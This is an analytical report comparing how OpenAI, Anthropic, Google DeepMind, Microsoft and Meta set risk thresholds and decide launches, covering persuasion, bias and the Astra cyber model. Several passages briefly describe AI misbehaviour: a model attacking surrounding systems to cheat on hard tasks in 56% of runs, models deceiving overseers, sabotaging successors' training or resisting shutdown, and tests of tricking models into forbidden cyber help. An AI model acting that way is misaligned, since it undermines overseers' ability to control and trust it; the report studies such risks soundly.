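Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may also lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. Such a release makes the world more dangerous whatever OpenAI does, and OpenAI's own safeguards then prevent less harm because an attacker can use the other model. Before lowering its requirements, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that such a release has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer.

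Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. They left out the clause's conditions, and the clause allows OpenAI to reduce safeguards but not remove them. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, said the race to the bottom was speeding up. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, said competitive pressure governed the company's decisions.

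The duty to announce the change should discourage OpenAI from using the clause lightly. The promise to stay more protective than the rival is weak because it ties OpenAI's standard to that of a careless competitor, plus a margin of unstated size. If every developer adopted the same clause, competition would lower their standards to just above those of the least careful developer. OpenAI can also take rivals into account without invoking the clause. When the SAG judges whether the safeguards for a launch are sufficient, one factor it considers is the risk that other companies' models already pose, and OpenAI has not committed to telling the public when this happens.

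The clause also fits poorly with the fourth criterion. OpenAI decides which risks to track by comparing a model with the tools of about 2021, so a danger stays on the list even if earlier AI models already pose it. But when OpenAI decides how much protection to require, the baseline changes with what is on the market.

### Persuasion leaves the list

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025 and did not make it a research category. In a one-paragraph explanation, it said persuasion did not fit the criteria, but did not specify which ones. It also said many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and pointed to its support for state laws on tracing the origin of AI-generated content and for C2PA, an industry group working on the same problem. OpenAI also had other ways to deal with the risk. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave,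 barred the use of its products to manipulate political views. The company restricted the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigators looked for influence operations among its users. It said it would keep studying how persuasive its models were and how they affected people's emotional well-being.

Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI who had founded a group to combat manipulated content, told Goldman and Kahn that the change was a mistake "given the increasing persuasive power of LLMs". He wondered whether OpenAI was just pursuing revenue. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at several research institutes, objected that persuasion might be "existentially dangerous to individuals", such as children or people who know little about AI. Her objection applies to the framework's whole design, because OpenAI sets its threshold at thousands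 of casualties and does not consider how badly a model might harm one person.

An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI replied that he thought it reasonable to deal with disinformation and other malicious persuasion through the terms of service. He said persuasion was hard to evaluate before release and was a vaguer, more ambivalent risk than help with a chemical attack or a cyberattack. He spoke anonymously because his employer had not authorised him to talk.

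He is right about the difficulty. In 2023 OpenAI had suggested testing whether a model could raise more money for charity than human writers, get people to install a browser extension, or change someone's politics through long chats with a digital "friend". Such tests can measure how much a conversation influences one person, but not how a model would affect an election. Persuasion also has good uses. Goldman and Kahn mentioned research at Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. If OpenAI had held back every model that scored high on persuasion, people would have lost that benefit too.

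But OpenAI had created the research categories partly for capabilities that nobody could yet measure rigorously. So the difficulty of testing persuasion is a reason to make it a research category, as OpenAI did with nuclear weapons, rather than remove it from the framework.

Unlike a launch review, terms of service govern what customers do after release, and a foreign propaganda unit will ignore them until somebody catches it. They also do little when the customer means no harm but the model itself manipulates people. After OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, the framework had no process for bringing a worrying persuasion test result to the SAG.

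In 2023 OpenAI's persuasion category included deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information), and in 2025 OpenAI moved parts of both to other categories. It put a model's attempts to deceive its overseers under undermining safeguards, and social engineering during an attack under long-range autonomy. The framework therefore still covers a model's ability to trick an engineer into giving up a password, but no longer covers its ability to sway a million voters.

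### Three risks against the five criteria

OpenAI has not shown how it scored persuasion, and the framework has no score for bias. The analysis below applies an outside reading of the published criteria to three hypothetical models: one that can coach a beginner through making a known pathogen, one that can hold millions of private conversations to shift votes, and one that gives worse results for Black people when lenders, employers and hospitals use it.

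| Criterion | Biological weapon | Persuasion | Racial bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plausible | Pass | Pass, through a long chain of events | Borderline |
| Measurable | Pass, through indirect tests | Probably fail | Borderline |
| Severe | Pass | Borderline | Borderline |
| Net new | Pass | Pass | Probably fail |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Pass | Probably fail | Probably fail |

Biological risk meets every criterion, since the criteria were written with such cases in mind. Few steps separate a model coaching someone from an outbreak. OpenAI has tests for five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to its release, although they are indirect because nobody can ethically run the real experiment. A serious outbreak could kill thousands of people, and OpenAI thinks a new pathogen of the worst kind could kill millions. Experts could already do some of this with the tools of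 2021, so the risk is net new because models could help beginners do it too. The harm also can't be undone once an infection is spreading.

Persuasion is harder to classify. Shifted votes could lead to mass death or economic ruin, but only through a war, a wave of violence or a disastrous policy, and many people would have to act along the way. Testers can measure a change in one person's opinion, but that change does not closely track any of those outcomes. OpenAI measures severity in deaths, injuries and dollars, so a stolen election does not qualify unless it leads to enough of those harms.

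Persuasion seems to meet the fourth criterion, that a risk be net new. Propaganda is old, but OpenAI's definition of net new includes scale and cost, and its stated concern in 2023 was that AI would make strong persuasion almost free. Persuasion probably fails the last criterion, since opinions usually change slowly and opponents can respond, although the result of an election may stand for years.

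Racial bias is easy to detect, because a tester can change the name in a request and compare the answers. But the criterion requires a test that tracks severe harm, and a gap between two sets of answers does not show how many people will suffer grave injury. Severe harm is conceivable if enough hospitals and banks rely on one model, but it would build up through a huge number of separate decisions. The last criterion is also harder to meet because a company can retrain the model and a court can order compensation, though neither helps a patient who has died of a missed diagnosis.

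Bias most clearly fails the fourth criterion, that a risk be "net new". This criterion concerns the dangers AI adds to the world, and people and older software discriminated on a vast scale long before 2021. A harm as old as racism therefore does badly on it, even if it is serious. This is a defensible way for a small group of specialists to choose priorities, but it isn't evidence that the harm is minor.

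AI self-improvement, which OpenAI does track, would also be hard to justify under the criteria if they were applied as strictly. A model that speeds up research causes harm only later, through what the research produces or because human overseers can no longer keep up. OpenAI justified the category by calling the risk plausible, net new and potentially irremediable. If OpenAI accepts a long chain of events there, it cannot exclude persuasion because the chain is long. OpenAI could answer that a runaway acceleration might leave no time to correct mistakes, whereas a society can recover from propaganda. The case for treating the two differently would then rest mostly on the fifth criterion, and on how confident one is that society would recover.

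### "Harmful manipulation" without a threshold

OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, but its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 covers much of the same subject under the name "harmful manipulation". OpenAI describes this as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", including influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion. The framework's other three categories of systemic risk are cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and loss of control.

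The law is probably a better explanation for this than a change of mind. OpenAI wrote the document to satisfy Californian and European rules. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and that framework still does not include persuasion.

| Risk | Preparedness Framework, December 2023 | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
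| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Tracked | Three tiers |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tracked | Three tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Research category | Listed, with methods still in development |
| AI self-improvement | Tracked, as part of model autonomy | Tracked | Part of loss of control, three tiers |
| Persuasion or manipulation | Tracked | Removed | Listed, no tiers |

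The tiers serve as capability thresholds. The second cyber tier, for example, covers a model that can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and the third covers one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many critical systems without human help. Those descriptions closely follow High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI sets no tiers for harmful manipulation and calls its approach there "exploratory". It says monitoring after release may deal with such risks better than tests before release.

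The newness of the subject does not fully explain why OpenAI published no tiers for manipulation. It published tiers for loss of control even though it also calls those exploratory, apart from the part on self-improvement. OpenAI could have drawn on the 2023 scale for a rough first set of manipulation tiers.

Listing manipulation still has some value. OpenAI's commitment to justify a model's remaining risks in writing now covers manipulation, so someone should have to write something about it. OpenAI must also publish its reasons within 30 days if it makes a material change to the framework, which would make it harder to drop the category quietly. The company can no longer tell an employee who raises the subject that it falls outside its safety rules.

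Suppose testers find that a new model is three times as good as the last one at changing people's political views. A similar jump in cybersecurity could move the model up a tier, and OpenAI would have to show that its safeguards were adequate for that tier. The framework sets no threshold for manipulation, so the finding would not create a condition for release. OpenAI's leadership could still delay the launch, but the testers would have to persuade them without a rule to cite.

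OpenAI's staffing may follow the same categories. When the company denied in August 2026 that it had disbanded its Preparedness team, a spokesperson told Constantin that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, which are the three tracked categories. The spokesperson didn't mention anyone responsible for manipulation, though people elsewhere in the company may well work on it.

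OpenAI's preference for monitoring makes sense for influence operations. A campaign involves many accounts working together, and investigators can see that pattern only once people are using the model. Monitoring is less suited to a model that is unusually persuasive with everyone, because no account stands out. Even when monitoring works, some voters will have talked to the model before investigators find the problem.

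### Astra reaches Critical

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, disclosed that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in its Astra model. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High. OpenAI therefore paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required.

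On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first model to receive that rating in any category. The evidence was much firmer than the forecasts that led OpenAI to hold back GPT-2. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws during training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious, more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the computer. It also combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

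In the same post, OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. In a test of attempts to trick the models into helping with forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI relied on separate filters and account monitoring to catch requests that Astra did not refuse. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI warned that the protections might interrupt customers' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

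Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI would have had to show that Astra, with its safeguards in place, scored no higher than medium, roughly the level of a tool that makes a hacker's work faster. Under the 2025 rules, it had to satisfy itself that the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk. It is hard to say which rules would have been stricter in practice, because the 2023 rules also let OpenAI take into account limits on who could use the model.

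The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, and the detailed safeguards in the appendix are for High models. When Astra arrived, OpenAI slowed the work, continued some of it under tighter controls, and described the new safeguards in blog posts. This arguably specified a Critical standard, since the framework did not require OpenAI to publish one in any particular form. But the company settled on the standard while the model was waiting for release, and it announced the designation and the clearance together. The threshold did delay Astra, as intended, but outsiders had no earlier standard they could use to check the decision to end the delay.

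On 18 August, between the first warning and the designation, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, citing Astra and the Hugging Face incident. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. The revision would bring together monitoring, alignment and security across training as well as release. OpenAI would check models at more stages, but it announced no plan to track more kinds of harm and did not mention persuasion.

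In late September 2026, OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its new practices for safety cases in training. Its November account of its safeguards from training to deployment was a separate document. As of early December, the company does not appear to have published a revised Preparedness Framework, which leaves the April 2025 version in force, with three tracked categories and no published Critical standard.

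## How Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta draw the line

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is one of about a dozen such rulebooks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first in September 2023, three months before OpenAI's beta version, and 11 other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. The rulebooks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta all cover biological weapons, but they differ on cyberattacks, nuclear weapons and manipulation, and on who makes the final decision.

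### Anthropic's four thresholds

The version in force, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It is about catastrophic risk, by which Anthropic means harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The company gives no figure for deaths or damage and handles the legal definitions in a separate compliance document. The policy has four capability thresholds:

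- **Known chemical and biological weapons.** The model significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe.
- **New chemical and biological weapons.** The model can replace the world-leading specialists, perhaps a few hundred people, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need. The weapons in question could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more.
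- **Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings.** People rely on the model so heavily, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. For now the main worry is a model inside an AI company that tampers with the training of its successors.
- **Automated research.** The model can do the work of top research teams or speed it up dramatically. Anthropic currently tests this only for research on AI itself.

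A model meets the automated research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. The company can also meet the threshold without such a model if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling means one year brings as much progress as two years would have before. For example, if better algorithms and more computing power used to multiply the effective scale of training by 9 in a year, the doubled pace would multiply it by 81. In July Anthropic added that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI's help.

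When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from the list. It also removed its references to cyber operations, which it had been assessing but had never made a formal category. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the new text and guessed that Anthropic now thought these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Under OpenAI's rules, Astra's hacking ability was enough to slow its development. Anthropic can hold back a model for the same reason, but its policy has no hacking threshold that would require it to.

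Bias, child safety and users' mental health are also outside the policy. Anthropic says it considers non-catastrophic risks important too, and that its Usage Policy (the rules for customers) and its research on societal impacts deal with other concerns.

### Who can say no at Anthropic

Anthropic's specialists write a Risk Report on the company's models, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and deployment. The RSO's duties include approving deployment decisions, which is more power than OpenAI gives its Safety Advisory Group. But Anthropic does not explain in the policy what happens if the RSO refuses approval and the chief executive wants to go ahead.

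The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, normally learn of the decision afterwards. Both must approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose it. Requiring extra approval here makes sense because the argument will tempt a company under competitive pressure and is hard for outsiders to check. OpenAI also lets its reviewers consider rivals' models, but has no such requirement. The weakness of Anthropic's rule is that people inside the company, likely the chief executive and the RSO, must judge whether the argument was a major factor.

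In April 2026 the Trust gained the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers (Anthropic, 2026), but it did not gain a general veto over launches.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, so it can release a new model between reports. If that model is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed publicly, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis of the model's risks. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section on the review before internal deployment.

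Employees can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously, and they can send the report to an executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a director. At least 200 employees see each Risk Report in full. Before July all regular-clearance staff did, but Anthropic decided that some of the material was too sensitive. These are real protections for an employee worried about pathogens, but the policy does not cover how Claude talks to teenagers, so an employee cannot report a concern about that as a breach.

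### The promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. The policy was never quite a firm promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready, though many people took it as one. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival close to causing a disaster. The second extended the exception to any rival about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, a model could reach a threshold before its safeguards were ready, in which case the company committed to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels".

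The rewrite removed the commitment. Anthropic's main reason was that the danger from AI depends on what every developer does. It argued that if one company stops while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the company that stopped loses its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund reported another reason, which applies to any threshold that can block a launch. Under the old policy, reaching a threshold could have forced Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one.

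What is left is a promise to delay in two situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
| --- | --- |
| It has, or will soon have, a model past the automated research threshold, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | To delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good |
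| A competitor has a clearly better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

The first situation will be rare if Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is right that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The second requires strong evidence about the safety of every rival, which is hard to get from outside. In April, Anthropic added a reminder that it can pause whenever it sees fit, as any company can. The current text says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

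Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They thought it could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it and explained why. They considered the last option the most honest. They still worried that dropping the promise made Anthropic more likely to release an unacceptably risky model, because breaking a public promise would have brought scrutiny that a frank Risk Report will not. They suggested that Anthropic could at least require board approval for models above a certain level of ability.

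They are probably right that a promise nobody expects the company to keep is worth little to the public, but it may have been worth more inside Anthropic. A safety researcher who thought a launch premature could once point to the published promise and ask how the launch was compatible with it. Now the researcher has to persuade colleagues on the merits, and they can answer that a delay would only help a less careful rival.

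### A threshold without a stop, and a stop without a threshold

The new arrangement had its first serious test in November 2026. On the 9th, Anthropic published a report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the company's automated research threshold. The next day, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom that the threshold had been met.

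Even a numerical threshold was hard to apply. METR's evaluators reviewed Anthropic's August figures, including unpublished ones, and calculated that AI progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, against a threshold of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considered it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. If a launch had depended on the answer, both sides could have cited credible experts.

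No launch depended on it. At this threshold, the policy calls for ambitious security projects, detailed logs of the company's AI development, systematic tests of Claude's alignment, better testing of its safeguards, and outside review, but not for a halt.

Three weeks later, on 30 November, Amodei nevertheless announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, which detect attempts to use a model for forbidden purposes, improved. The pause had already delayed some launches, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next generation of models from November to January, to improve alignment and protect the models from theft. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that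 model in research aimed at improving later ones.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Amodei called the training delay proactive and said no safety incident had prompted it. The company's shares rose about 7% that morning. Critics had been pressing Anthropic for weeks. More than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters on the day it went public, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab.

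Anthropic crossed a threshold on its list and did not have to stop. It then held back releases because of weak filters, although no threshold in its policy required this. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the field must slow down for a while, though Amodei still thinks a full stop is infeasible and undesirable. A chief executive who believes this can do more than the written policy requires, but the same policy would let a successor who disagreed release the same models.

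### Self-harm and child safety in Anthropic's tests

Anthropic tests for harms to ordinary users before launch. Its standard evaluations cover subjects in its Usage Policy, user wellbeing, bias, and political even-handedness. It publishes the results alongside those on weapons and sabotage.

Anthropic's 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 found that they did worse than their predecessors in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and that there was "room for improvement in some areas of child safety". Anthropic wrote that it had largely dealt with these problems by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, the standing instructions its chatbot receives before each conversation. It released both models and planned to correct the problems when training later ones.

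Mythos 5.1 also had mixed results. It gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had, but it did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations. Anthropic reported that the safety instructions on claude.ai again improved the model's behaviour, and the company again went ahead with the launch.

Changing the instructions is a sensible repair because it takes hours or days, much less time than retraining a model, and Anthropic can check that it works. This protects people who use Anthropic's own chatbot. But other companies build products on the same models and write their own instructions, so a person in distress using one of those products may still get the uncorrected behaviour.

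Despite these results, a failure on wellbeing might still block a release. The problems here may have been small, and Anthropic may have held back earlier versions that did worse. But the Responsible Scaling Policy sets no score for self-harm, bias or child safety at which the RSO must object. Anyone who wanted to delay Mythos 5 over its answers about suicide would have had to persuade the company that the new instructions were not enough.

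### Google DeepMind adds manipulation

Google DeepMind has a longer list. The current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* dates from 17 April 2026 and, according to an outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, was the first the company issued without a press release. The framework sets critical capability levels, at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company reduces that risk. It groups these levels under two headings. The first, misuse, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The second covers models that speed up AI research and models that escape human control.

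DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its list in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quoted the definition, which covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". DeepMind said the new level put into practice its earlier research on how generative AI manipulates people, and it promised more work on measuring the risk. A representative told Axios that the company had developed new evaluations that included human participants.

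Google built tests for a capability that OpenAI had left to its terms of service and monitoring. A worrying result at least has a defined consequence, since a model that reaches the critical level needs a documented response.

Google's category is narrower than its name suggests, however. Google classifies it as a form of misuse, so the typical case is a propagandist who uses the model on voters. A chatbot that makes a lonely user dependent on it because training rewarded it for pleasing people would not fit, since nobody is misusing it. The harm must also be severe in scale. The framework therefore covers the political half of the old persuasion problem and leaves most model behaviour to other parts of the company. Google DeepMind says it uses the framework alongside Google's AI Principles, which guide its safety practices more generally.

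In the same September update, Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the critical threats that need the most rigorous governance. It also said it applies some protections before a model reaches a critical level. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some domains.

In Google's review, testers first assess the risk a model would pose without protections. The company then adds protections, and the testers assess the remaining risk. Finally, someone must accept or refuse that risk, a decision Google calls a risk acceptance determination. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' terms, Google cannot deploy a model broadly until a designated internal body has approved a safety case for it.

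Google has been vague about which body decides. The February 2025 edition named DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council as examples, but did not specify which would decide a given case, or whether more than one would. A council may be harder to pressure than a single officer, since several people have to give way. But an engineer with a concern needs to know which council to write to, and outsiders cannot hold a council accountable without knowing that it made the decision.

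### Microsoft's two tracks

Microsoft uses a short list and a long list together. The short one is in its Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI's document of May 2026 has the same name), which Microsoft issued in February 2025 and revised a year later. It applies to "tracked high-risk capabilities", which Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a submission to the OECD, describes as abilities that need extra governance steps. These are help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; and advanced autonomy, which includes the ability to do AI research unaided.

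Under the first edition of Microsoft's framework, staff rate a model's risk in each of these areas from low to critical, before and after adding protections. They send the results and a recommendation to the executives responsible for AI governance, who make the final decision or delegate it. If Microsoft finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce, it promises to pause development and deployment until it can. Anthropic gave up a similar commitment a year later.

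The long list is in the Responsible AI Standard, which staff also used when they prepared files for the Deployment Safety Board. It applies to all of Microsoft's AI systems, from chatbots to software that screens job applicants. The Office of Responsible AI, a central team, looks after it. The edition that Microsoft published in 2022 sorted the difficult cases into three kinds:

| Kind of use | Meaning | Consequence |
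| --- | --- | --- |
| Restricted | Microsoft has set specific limits on this use, as it has for some kinds of facial recognition | The product team must keep to the limits |
| Sensitive | The system could affect someone's legal status or chances in life, injure them physically or psychologically, or threaten human rights | The team must report it to the Office of Responsible AI, which can add requirements or advise against the project |
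| Unsupported | People might foreseeably use the system this way, but Microsoft did not design or test it for the purpose | The team must tell customers |

The sensitive category would cover the loan adviser that treats immigrants worse, which none of the frontier frameworks cover. A system falls into this category if it could affect one person's chance of getting a loan, even if nobody has shown that thousands of people might die.

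In an early decision, Microsoft refused to provide facial recognition to a California law enforcement agency because of the risk of bias. The agency wanted it in officers' cars and body cameras, to scan the face of anyone they stopped. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, explained in April 2019 that the software had been trained mostly on pictures of white men, so the police would have held innocent women and members of minorities for questioning more often. Microsoft has since described the refusal as a result of its sensitive-uses review.

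The broad track has also led Microsoft to withdraw software over concerns far too small to count under the usual tests in a frontier framework. In June 2022, when it published the new Standard, the company announced that it would retire software marketed as able to read people's emotions from their faces. It cited privacy, the lack of scientific agreement on what an emotion is, and the difficulty of drawing conclusions that hold for people from different backgrounds.

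Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, wrote in the company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* that it had since "re-engineered" the Standard to respond faster as the technology changes. Microsoft also describes a central oversight process that checks before release whether teams have dealt with the risks appropriately.

Microsoft gave up much less business in both early decisions than it would by holding back a flagship model. Refusing one police agency lost it one contract, and retiring emotion recognition disappointed some customers of one service. Microsoft does not appear to have publicised a case in which a sensitive-uses review delayed a major model, and the India test of 2022 suggests that a team in a hurry could bypass even a specialised board. On paper, though, Microsoft is the only one of the four companies that assigns a named office to examine bias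 in a particular product and publishes when that office must be consulted.

### Meta's framework and its automated reviews

Meta began with the shortest list of risks of the four companies. Its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning that attackers could not cause it without that model. If the risk was critical and Meta could not reduce it, it would stop development. If the risk was high, Meta would keep the model inside the company until it had reduced the risk. Senior managers made the decision.

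On 8 April 2026 Meta replaced this with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which it described in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) as a broader and much more rigorous version. It published a Safety and Preparedness Report on its Muse Spark model at the same time. Meta said more care was needed because its models were becoming more capable and playing a more personal role in people's lives.

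Most of Meta's launches are new features in apps that more than a billion people use, rather than frontier models. For years, human reviewers examined these features for risks to privacy, children and the public, and had to approve them before release. In May 2025 NPR, the American public broadcaster, reported that internal documents showed Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. The team would check for itself that it had met the requirements, and a human would review the project only in some cases.

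Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would still use human expertise for "novel and complex issues". It also said it audited the automated decisions. But the documents NPR had seen showed Meta considering automation in areas including AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content.

The two accounts are easier to reconcile than they look. Changing the colour of a button in a teenager's account falls under youth risk but is harmless, and there must be thousands of such changes. Having people review them all would waste their time and teach them to approve things without thinking. The danger is that a risky change will be sorted with the harmless ones. A feature that lets a chatbot remember what a 14-year-old told it last week may look like a small product improvement to the engineers who fill in the form. A human reviewer might notice the problem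 without being asked, but an automated system depends heavily on the description written by the team, which wants to launch.

Meta's changes also took away human reviewers' power to hold up a release by withholding their approval, which was in effect a power to escalate. An audit after launch can find a mistake, but it comes too late to stop the release.

### Does a short list make a stop more credible?

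Three of the companies give similar reasons for keeping their lists short. Anthropic wants its policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, rather than "expand it to address every obligation we face". Microsoft reserves its framework for the highest-priority risks, and Google reserves its own for those that warrant the strictest governance. The practical claim behind this is that executives will take a stop seriously if safety staff can order one for only three or four terrible risks, but will learn to bargain over stops if there are 50 possible reasons for one.

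OpenAI's handling of Astra supports the claim. The company restricted work on the model within a day of deciding that it might be Critical, and it probably would not have acted as quickly over a politeness score.

Anthropic's experience suggests that a short list of safety issues doesn't make a promise to pause easier to keep. Its list is very short, and it still gave up the promise. The promise was hard to keep because a pause would cost Anthropic revenue while rivals carried on, and a shorter list doesn't change that. A pause over pathogens costs as much revenue per week as a pause over bias. A short list may even make the problem worse, because if each entry can halt the whole company, everyone there has a strong interest in finding that the model falls just below the line.

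Critics of short lists object that every harm left off the list becomes negotiable. The release of Mythos 5 supports this objection. The model's answers about suicide had got worse in some respects, and the company found a partial remedy, then launched the model without a published standard for how much decline it would accept. Meta's automation supports the objection too, because the human reviewers who lost most of their work were those who handled harms outside the frontier framework.

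But listed harms are negotiable too. OpenAI's leadership decides whether safeguards are sufficient, and Anthropic's chief executive and RSO decide whether a risk is acceptable. When a harm is listed, somebody has to write down why the launch is safe enough, whereas a person concerned about an unlisted harm has to show why it is not.

Negotiation is also the right way to handle some problems. A new model that is slightly worse at one kind of sensitive conversation may be better at several others, and keeping users on the old model also harms some people. Few people would want a rule that blocked a launch over any decline in any score, especially since small differences between test results often arise by chance.

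Microsoft's refusal to supply the police with facial recognition suggests another way to protect people from the smaller harms. Microsoft had a rule that sent the case to an office with the authority to examine it, so it did not need to put facial recognition on the same list as nerve agents. A company could do the same for a chatbot, without lengthening its frontier list, by deciding in advance how much worse the chatbot's answers about self-harm may get before it delays the consumer version, and by naming the person who can order the delay. This would occasionally hold back a very profitable product for days or weeks, and none of the four companies has publicly committed to that.

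| Company | Risks the frontier framework covers | Who decides | Strongest power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI, automated research | Chief executive and RSO; also the board and the Trust if the case relies heavily on rivals' risks | Refuse or delay a release; a duty to delay in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment | An internal governance body | Refuse to approve the safety case, which prevents broad deployment |
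| Microsoft | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | Pause development and deployment |
| Meta | Cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons in 2025; a broader framework since April 2026 | Senior managers, under the 2025 framework | Stop development, under the 2025 framework |

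## Bias: Google's Gemini images and the argument over whether fairness is safety

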